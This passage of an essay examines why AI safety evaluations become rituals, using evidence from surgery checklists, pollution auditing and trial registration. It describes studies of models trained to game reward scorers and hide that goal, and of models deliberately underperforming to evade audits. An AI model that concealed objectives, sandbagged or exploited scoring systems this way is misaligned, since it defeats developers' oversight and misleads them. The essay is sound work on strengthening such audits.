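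Patents and articles are indirect measures of attention. A company that withdraws a profitable drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and it may run the extra trials because regulators demand them. The evidence that companies' activity rises and falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the researchers' explanation. Still, the causes of forgetting that the researchers describe are common at AI developers. They include staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and a long period without errors.

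If the theory applies to AI, the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 will be hardest to sustain after a year or two without a known incident. By then, someone may propose spending less on monitoring because the monitors never find anything. A company can make the lesson harder to forget by building it into its tools. For instance, its software could block a cybersecurity evaluation from starting unless a monitor is running. The company should also record why the rule exists, so that a later engineer who finds it inconvenient knows what happened without it.

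### Why busy organizations do not improve

Improving a test takes time that staff could spend running it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why so many improvement programs fail. It treats a team's output as the time it spends working multiplied by its capability. Time spent on improvement raises capability, but only after a delay. Without maintenance, capability slowly declines.

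A team under pressure can raise its output at once by skipping improvement work, because its capability does not fall right away. When capability does fall, the team misses its targets again and has even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. It differs from a competency trap because the team's problem is a lack of time to improve its work, however well practiced the team is.

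In an invented example, an AI evaluation team has 100 working hours a week. It spends 80 running tests and 20 checking and repairing the tests, which keeps its capability steady at 1 unit of useful evidence per hour. When the team stops all repairs to keep up with releases, its capability starts to fall by 5% a month.

| Month | With repairs, weekly evidence | Without repairs, weekly evidence |
|---|---|---|
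| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 |
| 5 | 80 | 81 |
| 6 | 80 | 77 |
| 8 | 80 | 70 |
| 11 | 80 | 60 |

The team does better for five months and worse from the sixth, but its cumulative total doesn't fall behind until the 11th month. A manager who reviewed the decision after six months would probably call it a success. The example also optimistically assumes that someone can count useful evidence. A manager who counted completed tests instead would see output rise by a quarter and never fall.

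Managers can also draw the wrong lesson when pressure appears to work. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager who needs six more hours of work a week from each employee demands more effort. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees six more hours of work, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. Repenning and Sterman call this superstitious learning too.

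Adding a better process does not help if nobody has time to use it. One company in the study spent millions on a new product development process and launched many extra projects in anticipation of its benefits. Engineers had to learn the new tools while doing their usual work, so they cut corners and hid it. Managers blamed a lack of discipline. One engineer praised the new process but had yet to work on a project that followed it. Engineers at another company also hid problems, and they called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

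These case studies have no comparison group, and the theory first came from two projects at a single carmaker, so they cannot show how common the trap is. But they suggest asking how many hours between releases an evaluation team can spend on work other than producing scores. AI may ease the shortage of time, since it can already write much of the code for a new test, but it could also worsen the shortage if managers respond by asking for more tests.

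### The surgical checklist

Regulators can try to break such a pattern by making a good practice compulsory. Researchers have studied similar surgical safety checklists both when hospitals adopted them with support and when a government pushed for their use across a province, which allows an unusually clear comparison.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. At three points in an operation, the team stops to check items aloud, such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

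In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them soon reported near-perfect use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

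The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one Haynes and colleagues found. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to halving. The results may differ partly because the earlier Haynes study had no comparison hospitals and included places where surgery was much riskier to begin with.

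The rest probably comes from how hospitals introduced the checklist. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams trained the staff. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many Ontario hospitals had probably not really used the checklist, whatever they reported. Pickering and colleagues (2013) found some support for this when they watched 294 operations in English hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the first incision in 87% of operations, but covered every item in only about half of those. They attempted the final check in 9% of operations.

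A later program in South Carolina suggests that the checklist can work on a larger scale. In the fourteen hospitals that completed the voluntary program, which included training and coaching, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in three years, while it rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a voluntary program may also be better run in other ways, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

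A mandate can make people carry out a step and record it. It can also give a nurse who wants to stop a hurried surgeon a rule to point to. But it cannot make the surgeon listen to the answers, and when the government counts only completed forms, hospitals have little reason to find out whether anyone is listening. A law that requires AI developers to run and report evaluations has the same limits. It would probably help most at a developer that does no testing, and least at one that already runs a full set of weak tests.

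### Who pays the auditor

A regulator can also change what people gain by telling the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client.

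The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

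Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

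The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence than the studies of launches or checklists because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. The repeat measurements were probably important, since an auditor who falsified 10 readings would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once if each reading had a one-in-five chance of being repeated by engineers.

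Six AI companies promised under the White House Accord to hire auditors, but each company hires its own, which is closer to Gujarat's old system. Paying auditors from a shared fund and assigning them at random would be a fairly simple reform. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because an engineer can check a chimney's emissions with a second probe, but nobody can check how dangerous a model is that way. The nearest equivalent is to run the AI test on a model with a known fault.

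### Planting a fault

Some organizations already test a routine by planting faults for it to find. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled fake weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Uneventful flights could not have shown how much the screeners were missing.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a similar exercise at Anthropic. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model also learned to conceal this goal. Four other teams, who knew only that something was wrong with the model, tried to find out what it was.

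Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This result is a useful warning about outside evaluators who get only that kind of access, but it is weak evidence about how often the methods work, because the teams tested only one model. Even if each team's success counted as a separate trial, three out of three would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of faults, testers would have to find 29 different faults in a row.

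*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their colleagues, describes an exercise in which a red team trained five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability. A second team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming. Giving the models a little extra training on the test revealed the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that were not underperforming, which could lead to false accusations. A developer that had never run such an exercise might have trusted its ordinary tests to catch the problem.

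Anthropic has since used its hidden-goal model to measure how well AI agents audit other models. In July 2025 it reported that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that combining many investigations raised this to 42%. Both rates are low, but few developers publish any detection rate for the tests in their system cards. Publishing one would let readers calculate how much a passed test should reassure them.

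Testing with planted faults can become a ritual if the people who plant them want the test to succeed. They may choose faults that are easy to find, or reuse the same ones until the testers know what to look for. Planted faults may also differ from those that develop during ordinary training, so a good score on the former may not carry over to the latter. It would help if an outside body planted the faults, varied them, mixed in clean models and published the misses. The testers should not know which release contains a planted model, or they may check it more carefully than usual.

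### Deciding in advance what a result would change

An easier measure is for the team to write down, before running a test, which result would change which decision. If nobody can name such a result, the test fails one of the two conditions for an effective evaluation.

The best evidence that advance commitments matter comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, researchers had to register that outcome before they started, and only 2 of 25 trials found a benefit. Treatments and standards of care also changed over the period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But it made it harder for researchers to present a failed trial as a success by picking a different main outcome afterwards.

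Some AI developers decide before a test which results would cause concern. OpenAI does this for its automated tests, and Amazon's researchers fixed their limits before they studied whether a model helped people plan attacks. Amazon's trial is the better example because the model exceeded a limit and the company then changed the model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It could still say, for each test it runs, what result would lead it to investigate further.

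The written rule can also be ineffective. A company can set a limit that no model will reach, or decide after a bad result that the rule never applied, as xAI did with its coding model. Medical researchers break their commitments too. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes in some way. They could discover this only because the plans were public. A rule that an AI company keeps private protects much less, unless an auditor has a dated copy and can compare it with what the company did.

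### Expiry dates

A test with an expiry date stops counting as evidence on that date unless someone shows that it still works. Tyre and Orlikowski's findings support the idea indirectly, because an expiry date gives people another chance to change a test after its use has become habitual. The failed stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also supports it indirectly, because the warning would have come three quarters earlier if their regulator had had to renew the statistical model every quarter with current data. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that developers need to update safety arguments for AI frequently because its abilities and knowledge of its risks change quickly.

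American states tried something similar with government agencies. Starting in 1976, they passed "sunset" laws, 36 states in all, under which an agency would close on a set date unless legislators renewed it. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states, about a third of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of time, and legislators renewed most agencies anyway. The agencies may have deserved renewal, but the experience shows how easily it becomes automatic.

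Published safety frameworks rarely, if ever, give individual tests an expiry date. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest, because the company has to reassess the risks every three to six months, but it can reuse old tests in a new report.

Because AI changes quickly, it would make more sense to tie a test's expiry to what models can do than to the calendar. For example, a question set might expire once any model scores above 80%, or when a company trains its models to refuse that kind of question. To renew it, the team would have to show that the test still detects a planted fault, which is harder to fake than a signature. The company could keep using an expired test to compare models, as long as it no longer cited the result as evidence of safety.

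### Looking for evidence that the model is dangerous

To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for reasons a safety argument might be wrong. Developers would record each doubt, or "defeater", such as "The model may have recognized the test", next to the claim it challenges. Before the argument is complete, they must refute each doubt with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted doubts stay on file so that later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered a concern. Developers can also write a "counter-case", which argues for the opposite conclusion.

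An experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) suggests that imagining the opposite result can change how people judge evidence. Students with strong views on the death penalty read studies for and against its power to deter crime. Most people rate the study they agree with as the better one, and telling students to be fair and unbiased did little to stop this. It helped to ask them whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way had it reached the opposite result. After a model passes a test, an evaluation team could similarly ask itself whether it would have accepted a failing result or started looking for faults in the test.

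There is much less evidence that this makes real systems safer. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) found little or no research on whether safety cases lead to safer systems, despite more than 20 years of academic work on them. They say the same is true of most ways of managing safety. Experts have also disagreed about the format. Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to replace its safety cases with "risk cases", but the ministry rejected the idea after reviewing it, according to Feakins and colleagues.

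Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. Anthropic also has colleagues look for weaknesses in each draft Risk Report, and external reviewers have examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme against the company. Both reviews are real attempts to find contrary evidence, but Anthropic's reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model.

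A list of doubts can become a formality if the person who writes the safety argument also writes and refutes every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby expect new AI companies to feel pressure to copy existing frameworks, and a company could copy a list of doubts just as easily. Giving someone the job of disagreeing may not solve this. In an experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), people who heard a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than those who heard an assigned devil's advocate. The assigned critic mostly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. A developer would probably do better to find employees who doubt a test and give them the time and the models to show that it is flawed.
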